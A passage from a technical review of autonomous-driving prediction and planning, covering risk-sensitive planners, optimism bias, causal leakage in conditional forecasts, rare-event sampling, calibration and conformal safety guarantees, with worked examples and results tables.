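$$\alpha\,\rho(\hat r-r)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,\sigma,\tau)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

The first term pulls the two risk figures together, and its weight $\alpha$ grows during training. The KL term selects, among the many distributions with the right average, one close to the original forecast. The function $\rho$ is

$$\rho(u)=\begin{cases}s|u| & \text{if } su\le 1,\\ \log(su) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

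with a scale $s>0$. Underestimates of risk therefore incur a penalty that grows linearly, while the penalty for large overestimates grows only logarithmically. (As printed, the function drops from 1 to 0 at $su=1$, so the second line probably lacks a "+1".)

In the main experiment, a simulated robot car drove along a straight road while a pedestrian crossed either slowly or quickly. Nishimura and colleagues measured danger with a score, averaged over 500 episodes, that is high when a collision is both close and imminent. When the planner computed CVaR itself from ordinary forecasts, the score was clearly higher with fewer than 16 samples. With RAP's forecasts, the score stayed low no matter how few samples the planner used.

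They then made the pedestrians 25% slower than in training, without retraining the model. Before this change, an ordinary forecaster and planner had a cost of 0.23. The table gives the costs after the change, for a tail of 5%.

| Forecasts and decision rule | 64 samples | 1 sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasts, expected cost | 0.44 | not reported |
| Ordinary forecasts, CVaR | 0.37 | 0.46 |
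| RAP forecasts, expected cost | 0.34 | 0.34 |

RAP removed about half of the added danger. With 64 samples, its advantage is small compared with the stated uncertainty of 0.02 on each figure. With one sample, the ordinary CVaR is just that sample's cost, so it adds no caution. RAP's robot drove more safely but strayed somewhat further from its target speed.

This planner draws its samples once, for an initial trajectory, and then optimises the trajectory against them. This is a weakness because the distortion matches the CVaR only for the trajectory that the encoder received. For example, the main danger may change from a slow pedestrian to a fast one when the robot slows down.

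On recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, Nishimura and colleagues tested only the forecasts. At a risk level of 0.95, the best of 16 forecasts ended 10.1 m from the recorded position, compared with 3.8 m for the ordinary model. This distortion is intended, but it makes the forecasts useful only for planning. Their average cost was an almost unbiased estimate of the CVaR, with a mean error of 0.03, but it was off by 0.43 in a typical scene. That is a large error if the test used the paper's cost formula, whose value cannot exceed about 1. At a risk level of 1, the estimates were too low on average.

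The extra encoder took more than four days to train on one graphics card, compared with about six hours for the CVAE. Nishimura and colleagues warn that RAP may be inadequate for extremely unlikely but catastrophic events. The target $r$ comes from the frozen model's samples, so an outcome that the model never produces cannot affect $r$. Some of the distorted forecasts were dangerous only because they were unrealistic.

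Zhao and Soatto consider RAP prone to excessive caution, like other risk-sensitive planners. Their planner also distorts the forecast, but it keeps some ordinary futures. For each candidate plan, it averages the cost over two ordinary samples and eight that a diffusion model has steered towards a collision with that plan. This mixture scored 86.6 overall, compared with 83.5 for CVaR, and it scored 100 with the walking pedestrian. Using only adversarial samples lowered the score in the single-pedestrian scenes from 87.1 to 62.1. The 80% share of adversarial samples is an engineering choice, not an estimate of how often people behave this way.

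### Contingency and risk-aware planners since 2025

Like LookOut, *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) uses one branching point and a separate branch for each selected future. Its planner adapts how long to postpone the decision, whereas LookOut always branches after one second.

*CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to generate the trajectories of the ego vehicle and the other agents together. It generates three four-second opening segments and three continuations of each. Within each group of three continuations, it scores every ego trajectory in all three futures and averages the scores with equal weight.

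CoPlanner's method is called contingency planning, but unlike LookOut, it evaluates each eight-second ego trajectory as if the car had to follow it to the end, so a plan gets no credit for leaving the car free to respond later. All the futures in a group also share the same first four seconds of traffic. When the program picks the group with the best average, it may therefore favour one in which the other drivers happened to be accommodating.

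On nuPlan's Val14 set with reactive traffic, CoPlanner scored 79.0 without post-processing, and Diffusion Planner scored 75.3 after Zhong and colleagues retrained it on their own selection of data. But Zhang and colleagues list 82.8 for Diffusion Planner on the same test, so CoPlanner's lead may depend on the training data. With rule-based post-processing, averaging over several futures scored 93.13, while conventional four-second scoring reached 92.95. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their planner does not assign probabilities to the futures and can fail if all of them are infeasible.

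Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, apply CVaR to the choice among 64 candidate ego plans. For each plan, a network predicts outcomes under four learned "future conditions" and summarises them as ten quantiles of a score in which higher is better. With $\mu$ for the mean, $s$ for the standard deviation across conditions and CVaR for the average of the two lowest quantiles, the plan's rank depends on

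$$\mu-0.5\,(\mu-\mathrm{CVaR})-0.1\,s.$$

If costs count as negative scores, keeping speed in the junction example gets $-10-20-3=-33$ and braking at once gets $-20$, so this rule brakes.

RiSE-Drive scored 94.2 on NAVSIM, against 93.1 for DrivoR, which supplies its candidate plans. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic images, the score rose from 35.7 to 39.5. Most of the gain came from better predictions of each plan's outcome. The risk-sensitive ranking contributed little, since adding it as the last step raised the NAVSIM score only from 93.9 to 94.2 and the score on a harder set from 50.6 to 51.3. The progress score on NAVSIM fell slightly, from 89.1 to 88.7. The meaning of the four conditions is also unclear. Training requires a target outcome for every plan under every condition, but a recording contains only one future, and the paper does not explain where the other targets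 come from.

With few samples, CVaR can become the worst-case rule. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that draws ten futures from a diffusion model, without probabilities, and penalises the worst tenth of the safety violations. That is one sample, so at each moment the planner considers only the future that is worst at that moment. It may respond to one future after one second and to another after three, even though no single sample contains both events.

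No decision rule can make up for futures that are missing from the samples or appear too rarely. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) therefore corrects the CVaR of predicted clearances rather than treating it as a guarantee of safety. It compares the predicted clearances with those that later occurred and uses the errors to adjust the estimate for the plan that the car selects.

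## What the ego vehicle controls and what it does not

The decision rules in the previous section score each plan against futures that the car cannot choose. Each sample from a joint model pairs an ego trajectory with a future for the traffic, but the car controls only the ego trajectory. If a program scores the samples and follows the ego trajectory from the best one, the other drivers may not behave as they do in that sample. Choosing a plan this way would be sound if prediction and planning were the same task, which is an assumption behind GenAD's argument for a single generator.

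### The best sample also has the best traffic

Write $R(\tau,Y)$ for the reward of plan $\tau$ when the traffic follows future $Y$. The shortcut looks for the sample $s$ with the highest reward,

$$\max_s R(\tau_s,Y_s).$$

This maximises over both the car's behaviour and the traffic's, whereas the expected-cost rule optimises only the car's plan and averages over what the traffic might do.

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the error with two actions. Each has two equally likely outcomes, and the car cannot influence which one occurs.

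| | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

A search for the best outcome selects action 1, because 10 is the highest number in the table, even though action 2 is better both on average and in the worst case. This is *optimism bias*, where the planner prefers a plan because things outside the ego vehicle's control happen to go well in the sampled future. Drawing more samples makes the bias worse. If half the samples use each action, the planner chooses action 1 half the time when it draws one sample, but 94% of the time when it takes the best of ten. A more accurate model would not help, since the example already assumes that all the probabilities are right.

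Villaflor and colleagues aimed this criticism at two 2021 methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings and treat states, actions and rewards as one long sequence. Trajectory Transformer generates many continuations of the sequence and keeps those with the highest predicted *return*, or total reward. Decision Transformer takes a desired return as input and outputs the action most likely to go with it. If the desired return is 10, that can only be action 1.

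GenAD and ORION each draw one sample and follow the ego trajectory it gives, so they do not have this bias. Adding a step that ranks whole scene samples by how good the outcome is for the ego vehicle would introduce it.

### Separate latent variables for the car and the world

The SPLT Transformer planner addresses this problem with two CVAEs trained on the same recordings. One models the car's policy, and its latent variable $z^\pi$ stands for a way of driving, such as following closely or keeping a distance. The other is a *world model*, which predicts how the scene changes in response to an action. Its latent variable $z^w$ stands for what the surroundings do, such as whether an oncoming car turns.

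Both variables are discrete. Each has at most four components with two possible values, so there are up to 16 ways of driving and 16 ways the world can respond. The program plans as follows:

1. It takes all combinations of $z^\pi$ and $z^w$, at most 256, and holds both values fixed for the whole horizon.
2. For each combination, the policy model predicts an action, the world model predicts the next state and reward, and the two continue in turn.
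3. With $R_{ij}$ for the return of way of driving $i$ under response $j$, the program chooses the $i$ that attains $\max_i\min_j R_{ij}$.
4. The car executes the first action, and the program starts again.

In the example, the worst outcomes are −10 and 4, so this rule selects action 2. Because the latent values stay fixed, computing time grows linearly with the horizon, rather than exponentially as it would if the search branched at every step.

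A planner with separate variables does not have to prepare for the worst case. It could instead average over the responses, but it would need to know how likely each one is. SPLT's prior is uniform in every scene, so it does not show which responses are more likely. Preparing for the worst case does not require probabilities, but it risks the excessive caution described in the previous section.

Villaflor and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car following another along a straight line. Half the time, the leading car brakes as late as possible and stops just before the 70 m mark. Otherwise, it speeds away. There is no advance sign of which will happen. The ego vehicle earns reward for distance covered and loses 100 points if it crashes.

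| Method | Average return | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 78.5 | 100 |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100 |
| Trajectory Transformer, aggressive search | 67.3 | 91.7 |
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50 |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned return | 73.4 | 100 |
| Plain imitation | 58.0 | 100 |
| Best controller in the training data | 78.6 | 100 |

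When its target was the highest return in the data, Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. Trajectory Transformer was safe under its default settings, but only because its search stayed close to typical driving, and its return was no higher than that of imitation. It began to crash once the search was wide enough to find futures with a high return that depended on the leading car not braking.

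The results in the CARLA simulator are less clear. The NoCrash benchmark tests driving in dense traffic in a town absent from the training data, and the Leaderboard routes add lane changes and motorways.

| Method | NoCrash success (%) | Leaderboard score | Leaderboard collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 96.3 | 68.5 | 1.9 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 89.0 | 55.7 | 3.2 |
| Decision Transformer, highest return | 92.0 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
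| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned return | 96.0 | 70.4 | 1.5 |
| Plain imitation | 95.3 | 51.7 | 4.6 |
| Implicit Q-Learning | 99.0 | 66.5 | 2.1 |

Implicit Q-Learning, which estimates the value of actions directly without predicting futures, did best on NoCrash. The hand-tuned Decision Transformer did best on the Leaderboard routes, though finding the right target return requires trial runs or prior knowledge of the test. On the same routes, Decision Transformer with the highest target had slightly fewer collisions than SPLT, although its collision rate varied widely between training runs. The braking test clearly shows that optimism can cause crashes. SPLT's advantage over Trajectory Transformer in CARLA fits that explanation, but the comparison with Decision Transformer doesn't.

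### Latent variables that hide the effect of an action

Two separate networks can still encode overlapping information. SPLT's world encoder receives the ego vehicle's recorded actions along with the rest of its input, so $z^w$ could encode part of what the ego vehicle did.

In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) found signs of this problem in an earlier world model. Their model predicts the next top-down image of the traffic from the previous images, the ego vehicle's action and a latent variable $z$. In training, the posterior encoder receives the true next image. Suppose the recorded car brakes and the gap in front of it grows. The next image shows the larger gap, so the encoder can store that information in $z$, and the decoder can then predict the gap without using the braking action. If a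 planner later tries accelerating with the same $z$, the model may still predict a larger gap.

The remedy, *z-dropout*, replaces the encoder's $z$ with a random draw from the prior in a fraction of training steps. The draw contains no information about the next image, so in those steps the model can improve only by using the action. A possible drawback is that the decoder also relies less on $z$ for other drivers' intentions, because it can't reliably distinguish informative values of $z$ from random ones.

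Henaff and colleagues trained driving policies inside the model, using 45 minutes of recordings from a Californian motorway. They tested the policies among cars that replayed their recorded paths. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the car reached the end of the road section without colliding or leaving the road.

| Source of $z$ during policy training | Standard model | With z-dropout |
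|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the prior | 63.6 | 72.1 |
| Values inferred from recorded futures | 19.2 | 30.8 |

The inferred values did far more damage than random draws. Henaff and colleagues suggest that false effects partly cancel out across independent random draws, whereas a series of inferred values consistently describes what the recorded car did and can override the policy's own actions. In their main comparison, which used random draws throughout, z-dropout raised the success rate only from 71.8% to 74.8%, a difference within the variation between training runs. Given the 30.8%, z-dropout reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

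### Seeing a merge and making one

A planner can also give the forecaster a candidate plan and get a prediction of how others will respond, as Schmerling and colleagues' robot car did. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) phrases the question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" A model trained on recordings learns what B did when another driver chose X, which is slightly different.

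The narrow crossing from the discussion of scene samples, where each car goes first half the time, shows why this matters. B yields whenever A goes, so the probability that B yields given that A goes is 1. Two kinds of driver in car B could have produced this record. If B always gives way to a car that moves first, the ego vehicle can safely take A's place and go. But if B decides without regard to A, and A goes only after seeing B slow down, an ego vehicle that always went would meet B in the crossing half the time.

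A perfect joint model reproduces these outcomes but does not distinguish the two cases. Keeping only the samples in which the ego vehicle goes amounts to assuming that B will always give way. Independent draws produced impossible futures in the earlier example, but they would estimate the risk correctly for the driver who ignores A.

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) expresses the difference in causal notation. A conditional model estimates $p(y_B\mid\tau)$, the distribution of B's future given that we observed someone driving trajectory $\tau$. A planner needs $p(y_B\mid do(\tau))$, the distribution of B's future if the ego vehicle drives $\tau$ regardless of what B does.

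One simulation compared a forecast conditioned on the robot car's plan with what happened when the robot carried out that plan. A human-driven car and the robot car are both 15 m from the point where their paths cross, with the human at 8 m/s and the robot at 5 m/s. At these speeds the human will get there first, and the human also has priority, but the robot plans to accelerate hard and go ahead. In ordinary traffic between two human drivers, the slower car would rarely do this unless the faster one was giving way. The conditional forecast therefore shows the human always yielding and the cars never colliding. When the simulated robot carried out the plan, the human sometimes didn't yield, and otherwise began to brake much later than forecast. Conditioning on the whole plan had in effect given the predicted human driver advance notice of it.

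A CVAE's conditional prior can introduce the same flaw. Trajectron++ can take the ego vehicle's plan as an input. Its decoder receives the plan one step at a time, which is harmless, but its prior over $z$ receives a summary of the whole six-second plan. The forecast for the first second can then depend on what the ego vehicle will do in the sixth.

To measure the leak, Tang and colleagues split the ego vehicle's recorded future into three two-second parts and calculated how much each part improved the forecasts for the first two seconds. Nobody can react to a movement that has not happened yet, so the second and third parts should contribute nothing. Those two parts accounted for about 40% of the total improvement in final displacement error. When they removed the plan from the prior's input, this contribution fell to zero.

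The repair barely changed the best-of-six final error, from 3.76 m to 3.72 m, but it worsened a measure of the probability the model assigns to the recorded future. Any ranking based on recordings favours models that exploit the recorded drivers' reactions to each other, because those models predict the drivers' paths better. The average effect of the leak was only about a centimetre per part, and Tang and colleagues did not test whether it changed a planner's decisions on real data. They expect it to matter mainly in highly interactive scenes, which are rare.

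Removing the leak fixes only the timing problem. If a driver merged because someone waved them in, and the sensors missed the gesture, the recordings would still overstate how often merging makes others yield.

### The case for letting the traffic react

A planner can avoid all these errors by forecasting the traffic without reference to the ego vehicle's plan. *Separating the World and Ego Models for Self-Driving* (Sobal, Canziani and colleagues, 2022) builds such a planner from Henaff and colleagues' world model. Simple equations of motion predict the ego vehicle's movement, while the learned model predicts the traffic as if the ego vehicle kept its speed and direction. When a car directly ahead braked suddenly, this was the only one of four planners to react in time. Assuming that traffic does not respond to the ego vehicle's plan suits that situation, since a braking driver is unlikely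 to speed up again for the car behind.

In other situations, the assumption that other cars don't respond to the ego vehicle is wrong. When the other cars replayed their recorded paths, the independent planner crashed in 13.2% of runs. The best alternative, a learned policy whose world model did respond to the ego vehicle, crashed in 15.1%. In simulated traffic that could react, the independent planner did worse, crashing in 1.5% of runs compared with 1.0% for the alternative. Sobal and colleagues also changed the cost function along with the model, so they could not attribute the independent planner's strengths to the change of model alone. They kept the planning horizon short because cars that don't respond to the ego vehicle may eventually drive through it.

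Ignoring mutual influence is most harmful when the car has to merge into dense traffic. If the planner assumes that no driver will ever make room, it finds no safe gap, and the car waits indefinitely. *Tractable Joint Prediction and Planning over Discrete Behavior Modes for Urban Driving* (Villaflor, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in ten merging situations in CARLA, each with 20 arrangements of traffic.

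| Planner | Success (%) | Stationary too long (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete modes, traffic reacts | 96.5 | 2.2 |
| Same model, traffic forecasts fixed | 78.3 | 20.5 |
| CVAE with continuous latent variables | 71.8 | 24.3 |
| Imitation of the most probable mode | 50.2 | 46.5 |

Almost all the difference between the first two planners comes from runs in which the car stood still for too long. This strongly supports the argument that a planner should account for mutual influence. It doesn't show that one latent space should generate all the trajectories, since the CVAE planner did worse than the discrete model with fixed forecasts. Villaflor and colleagues suspect that random draws from a continuous space often missed the relevant manoeuvres.

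### Designs that combine reaction with separate control

In the 2024 planner, other vehicles can react to the ego vehicle, but the planner cannot choose how they react. Each vehicle has eight possible modes of behaviour. For every ego mode, the planner samples the other vehicles' modes eight times, using probabilities that depend on the present scene and not on the ego vehicle's plan. It then simulates all the vehicles one step at a time, so that each can respond to the others' current positions, and picks the ego mode with the highest average reward.

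The program therefore maximises only over what the ego vehicle controls, and other drivers can respond to the vehicle's movements only after they happen. This avoids optimism bias and the leak that Tang and colleagues found, but it doesn't remove the effect of cues missing from the data. The test also favours assertive driving, because CARLA's simulated drivers are designed to adjust to the car in front, whereas a real driver may be distracted or unwilling to give way.

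*Learning Multiple Probabilistic Decisions from Latent World Model in Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces LatentDriver, which also has separate components that exchange information. One part of the network represents the ego vehicle's next action as a mixture of six Gaussians. A provisional version of that action goes to a world model, which predicts a Gaussian over the scene's next latent state. Later layers of the planner use this prediction to revise the action.

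The provisional action is meant to prevent *self-delusion*, in which a sequence model treats its own past actions as evidence about what to do next. A planner trained on recorded actions can learn to copy the previous action instead of responding to the scene. Xiao and colleagues therefore train the world model on the planner's estimated actions rather than the recorded ones.

The ablation used Waymax, a simulator based on real driving recordings, and the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths. The arrival rate is the percentage of runs in which the car safely covers at least a given share of its route, averaged over thresholds from 75% to 95%.

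| Version | Arrival rate (%) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 87.4 | 3.8 |
| World model only | 54.5 | 17.9 |
| Action mixture only | 88.6 | 3.2 |
| Both | 94.8 | 2.3 |

LatentDriver's world model hurt performance by itself but helped when combined with the action mixture. Xiao and colleagues attribute the harm to self-delusion. In traffic that reacts, LatentDriver had an arrival rate of 94.1%, compared with 87.4% for the imitation planner PlanT. PlanT had a slightly lower collision rate, at 2.9% compared with 3.2%.

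LatentDriver chooses the action at the centre of the most probable of its six Gaussians, without comparing the consequences of the options. It therefore avoids optimism bias by imitating experts, as GenAD does. A planner could use LatentDriver's separate parts to test each action against several responses, but the published system doesn't do this.

Newer planners differ in how closely they connect prediction and planning. *Driving is a Game* (2025) integrates them in both directions and reports clearly better driving than earlier methods in interactive scenes, but acknowledges that simulated drivers show only some of the ways people behave. *JPPD* (2026) samples the futures of a robot and the obstacles around it together. Its overall gain is modest because a one-way forecast is good enough in easy scenes, so joint sampling helps mainly in rare interactions. JPPD then ranks complete joint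 futures, which can introduce optimism bias because pushing ahead scores well in any sample where the obstacle happens to give way.

*INTERACT* (2026) keeps prediction and planning as separate components. It makes one forecast of the traffic's reaction to each intention the ego vehicle might have, such as merging ahead of a car or behind it, and then refines the trajectory within that intention. The design assumes that other drivers respond to the ego vehicle's apparent intention and hardly at all to its exact path. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) points out that forecasts that depend on the ego vehicle's plan treat it as the leader and everyone else as followers, which may make the planner too aggressive.

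### Optimism in the world model itself

Separating the car's choices from the traffic's responses helps only if the predicted responses include bad ones. A planner that searches for the highest predicted value tends to find plans whose predicted value is too high. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and each prediction has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the ten predictions will be too high by about 1.5 points on average.

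In Henaff and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained only to minimise predicted cost achieved a cost of 0.05 inside the model but failed in every test run. Another policy, which also had to avoid situations where the model's predictions were uncertain, had a higher predicted cost of 0.13 but succeeded in 73.5% of runs.

*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the cause by adding failures to the training data. Poorly trained drivers and deliberate disturbances produce crashes in simulation, and an expert driving program labels every situation with the action it would have taken. The world model can then learn the consequences of mistakes, and the planner subtracts a penalty for predicted collision risk from each plan's value.

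The bias is severe in world models that generate video. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two of them, Vista and GEM, on 100 recorded accidents. Each model received the camera image from half a second before impact and the path the car actually took. Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. When there was no collision, the generated ego vehicle had most often departed from the given path, for example by stopping in time. In other videos the gap never closed or the other vehicle vanished. A model trained on a mixture of ordinary driving and accident videos generated the collision in 86% of cases, but it also produced false collisions in 8% of harmless clips from the accident dataset, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM.

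This difference affected the choice of plan. In 200 difficult NAVSIM scenes, two planners each proposed a trajectory and only one succeeded. Choosing with Vista's predictions gave an average score of 0.64 out of 1, and choosing with the new model's gave 0.78. Always picking the better trajectory would have given 0.96. In trials with a research van and a pedestrian dummy, Vista's predictions led to the right choice in every case before the dummy started to cross, but favoured braking in only 30% of cases once it was in the van's path. The new model's predictions favoured braking in every case while the dummy was crossing, and in 10% of cases before it started.

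## Rare events, unfamiliar scenes and unreliable probabilities

A model may leave out a dangerous future or misjudge its probability, and the usual error scores barely reflect either mistake. World models that turn recorded crashes into near misses are an extreme example.

### Events too rare to sample

Suppose a driver runs a red light in one of every 1,000 futures that a model generates for a junction. The probability that $n$ independent draws all miss this event is $0.999^n$. With 50 draws, the number that Casas and colleagues' planner used, it is 95%. Seeing the event at least once with 95% confidence takes

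$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2994.2,$$

or 2,995 draws. Estimating its probability with a standard error of 10% takes about 100,000.

A 0.001 probability that someone runs the red light at a junction is not negligible, because a car that passes 100 such junctions a day would meet a red-light runner about every ten days. Yet 50 draws from the model without a collision only show, with 95% confidence, that the model assigns a collision a probability below about 6%.

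Samplers that deliberately distort the forecast, such as those in LookOut and RAP, find dangerous futures with fewer draws, but the frequencies of those futures no longer match their probabilities. *Importance sampling* can recover the probabilities. It draws $z$ from a distribution $q(z)$ that makes the event more common, and weights each draw by $p(z\mid x)/q(z)$. If the event appears in 10% of the new draws, 29 draws are enough to see it at least once with 95% confidence. If the draws containing the event have an average weight of 0.01, its estimated probability is $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$. The weights are easy to compute for a Gaussian latent space. Finding the values of $z$ that produce the event is harder, and with hundreds of latent dimensions a few draws can have nearly all the total weight.

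Drawing more samples does not help if the model gives the event zero probability. The toy decoder from the discussion of multimodality, $y=2\tanh(10z)$, returns a position between −2 m and +2 m for every $z$, so it will never produce a driver who swerves by 3 m. Trained decoders also have limits, but those limits are unknown.

### No formula for the probability of a collision

Variational models usually can't calculate the probability of a collision, so it has to be estimated by counting samples. Their training maximises the ELBO, which is below the log-density of a future by an unknown amount. Safety requires an upper bound on collision probability, and the ELBO can only give a lower bound. If that lower bound is 0.1%, the model's true probability could still be 10%.

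When the decoder outputs a distribution, extra computation can close the gap. With $K$ draws of $z$ from the posterior encoder, the average

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(y\mid x,z_k)\,p(z_k\mid x)}{q(z_k\mid x,y)}$$

is an unbiased estimate of $p(y\mid x)$. But this is the density of one exact future. The probability of a collision is an integral over all the futures that contain one, which again requires sampling.

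With a deterministic decoder, even the density of a single future is hard to calculate. The decoder of Casas and colleagues turns 64 latent numbers per agent into 20 coordinates, so many values of $z$ lead to the same trajectory, and calculating its density would require finding and integrating over all of them. Cui and colleagues, who used a similar decoder in LookOut, list the missing likelihood and the need for many samples as its two major drawbacks. LookOut works around the missing likelihood with a separate network that assigns probabilities to 15 futures, but these add up to one, so any other future gets zero probability.

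Another solution is to predict a few explicit futures for each agent, with a probability for each. Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, use this approach to check the plans of a separate planner. For each agent $i$, their predictor outputs a probability $e_i$ that the agent exists and several possible futures $m$ with weights $w_{im}$. If $s_c(i,m)$ is 1 when candidate plan $c$ avoids future $m$ and 0 when it does not, the probability of no collision is

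$$P_c=\prod_i\Big[(1-e_i)+e_i\sum_m w_{im}\,s_c(i,m)\Big].$$

Suppose a pedestrian exists with probability 0.9, and the plan conflicts with futures with a total weight of 0.2. The factor for this pedestrian is $0.1+0.9\times0.8=0.82$. A second pedestrian with the same numbers lowers $P_c$ to 0.67. Multiplying the factors assumes that the two pedestrians act independently, which is wrong if they are crossing together. The calculation requires no random sampling, but its result is reliable only if the probabilities match reality.

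### When 80% should mean 80%

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies. If 80% of a calibrated model's samples show the oncoming car yielding in each of 1,000 encounters, about 800 of those cars will yield. If only 600 yield, the model is miscalibrated, because the oncoming car goes first in 400 encounters, twice as many as the model predicts.

To test calibration, researchers group forecasts by predicted probability and compare each group's probability with how often the predicted event happened. If a model's probabilities are estimated from 20 samples per scene, the estimate of a true 80% probability has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and this noise makes even a perfect model look overconfident. Calibration alone also doesn't make a forecast good. A model that predicts the average yielding rate in every scene is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish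 drivers who are likely to yield from those who aren't.

Some driving predictors come close to calibration on familiar data. In *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), the predicted mode probabilities closely matched observed frequencies. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026) reports calibration errors below 10% for the probability of a lane change, and below 6% for one model. It tests corrections including isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve that maps predicted probabilities to observed frequencies. In the yielding example, the curve would turn 80% into 60%.

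Li and colleagues tested their predictor in two simulated towns that were absent from its training data. Trajectories with a predicted collision risk of 35% led to collisions 24% of the time, so the predictor overestimated the risk. At the highest predicted risk that their system accepts, the observed collision rate was about 20%. Underestimating the risk would be more dangerous, because the car would accept unsafe trajectories.

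None of these measurements covers the share of samples from a latent variable model like GenAD that show yielding. According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), calibration has received much less attention than other aspects of uncertainty, and current systems often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in new or interactive ones.

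Best-of-K scores don't penalise confident wrong predictions. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the best-of-K error kept falling as a model made more predictions. A score that does penalise them stopped improving at three predictions for horizons of three and five seconds, and at six predictions for eight seconds.

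Better calibration can improve planning. In tests on pedestrian recordings, *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found higher success rates when the forecasts' confidence levels were close to correct, although the robot took somewhat longer routes. Small improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference, and a lower displacement error did not necessarily lead to better planning.

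### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* puts a region around a forecast and guarantees how often the region will contain the true outcome, without relying on the model's own probabilities. It works from errors measured on scenes that played no part in training. With 19 such scenes and a target of 90%, the steps are:

1. Run the forecaster on the 19 scenes and measure how far each forecast is from the recorded position.
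2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate the rank $k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $N$ is the number of scenes and $\alpha$ the accepted failure rate. Here $k=\lceil 20\times0.9\rceil=18$.
4. If the 18th error is 1.8 m, draw a circle with a radius of 1.8 m around the next forecast.

If the new scene comes from the same source as the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible ranks, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18. The argument holds even for a poor forecaster, although its circle will be large. It requires the scenes to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

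Researchers cover a whole trajectory by using its largest error at any time step, which turns the circle into a tube. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) counts a candidate trajectory as safe only if every constraint holds throughout such a tube. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that the correction brought the coverage of motorway forecasts close to its 95% target.

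Rare events remain a problem because high confidence requires a lot of data. A 99.9% confidence target needs at least 999 calibration scenes. With fewer, $k$ exceeds $N$ and the radius is infinite.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, while an engineer usually has just one. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a version that accounts for this. By its formula, a calibration set of 19 errors has a 5% chance of giving a true coverage below 77%. With 999 errors, that threshold rises to about 88%.

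Another weakness is that the guarantee averages over scenes. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) states that its guarantee does not hold for each scene separately. If road users interact closely in 5% of scenes and the region fails in all of them, 94.7% coverage in the other scenes still gives 90% overall. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) also points out that the region contains the required share of probability but may be far from the full set of reachable positions.

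*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* applies the method to the clearance of the plan the car selects, so the calibration also covers the optimism that comes from picking the best-looking plan. The researchers calibrated on 150 nuPlan sessions and tested on another 150, with a target of 90%.

| Estimate of clearance | Correction (m) | Plans certified (%) | Coverage (%) | Certified plans that collided |
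|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 1.43 | 68.7 | 93.3 | 1 of 150 sessions |
| CVaR, worst tenth of samples | 0.03 | 87.3 | 96.7 | 3 of 150 sessions |

The CVaR version certified many more plans, but more of them were unsafe. The difference was two sessions, which could be chance. Both results are well within the guarantee, which allows up to 10% of sessions to contain a certified plan that collides. That limit is much too loose to make a car safe by itself. The researchers also claim no guarantee for closed-loop driving, where each plan affects the next scene.

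### When a new plan makes the calibration obsolete

Conformal guarantees weaken when road users react to the ego vehicle. Suppose pedestrians stay within 0.5 m of their forecast positions when a car keeps well away from them. The planner adopts a radius of 0.5 m and starts to drive closer, and the pedestrians step aside by 1 m. The scenes are no longer exchangeable because the forecast errors differ from those used to set the radius.

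In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. Their forecaster ignored this reaction. With a radius calibrated only once, coverage fell from the 90% target to nearly zero. Recalibrating after every change of plan did not prevent the fall at first, because each new plan relied on errors measured under the previous one.

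Their remedy adds a margin for the pedestrian's reaction to the next plan. If $q$ is the conformal radius measured under the current plan, the new radius must satisfy

$$r_{\text{new}}\ge q+\kappa\,|r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}|,$$

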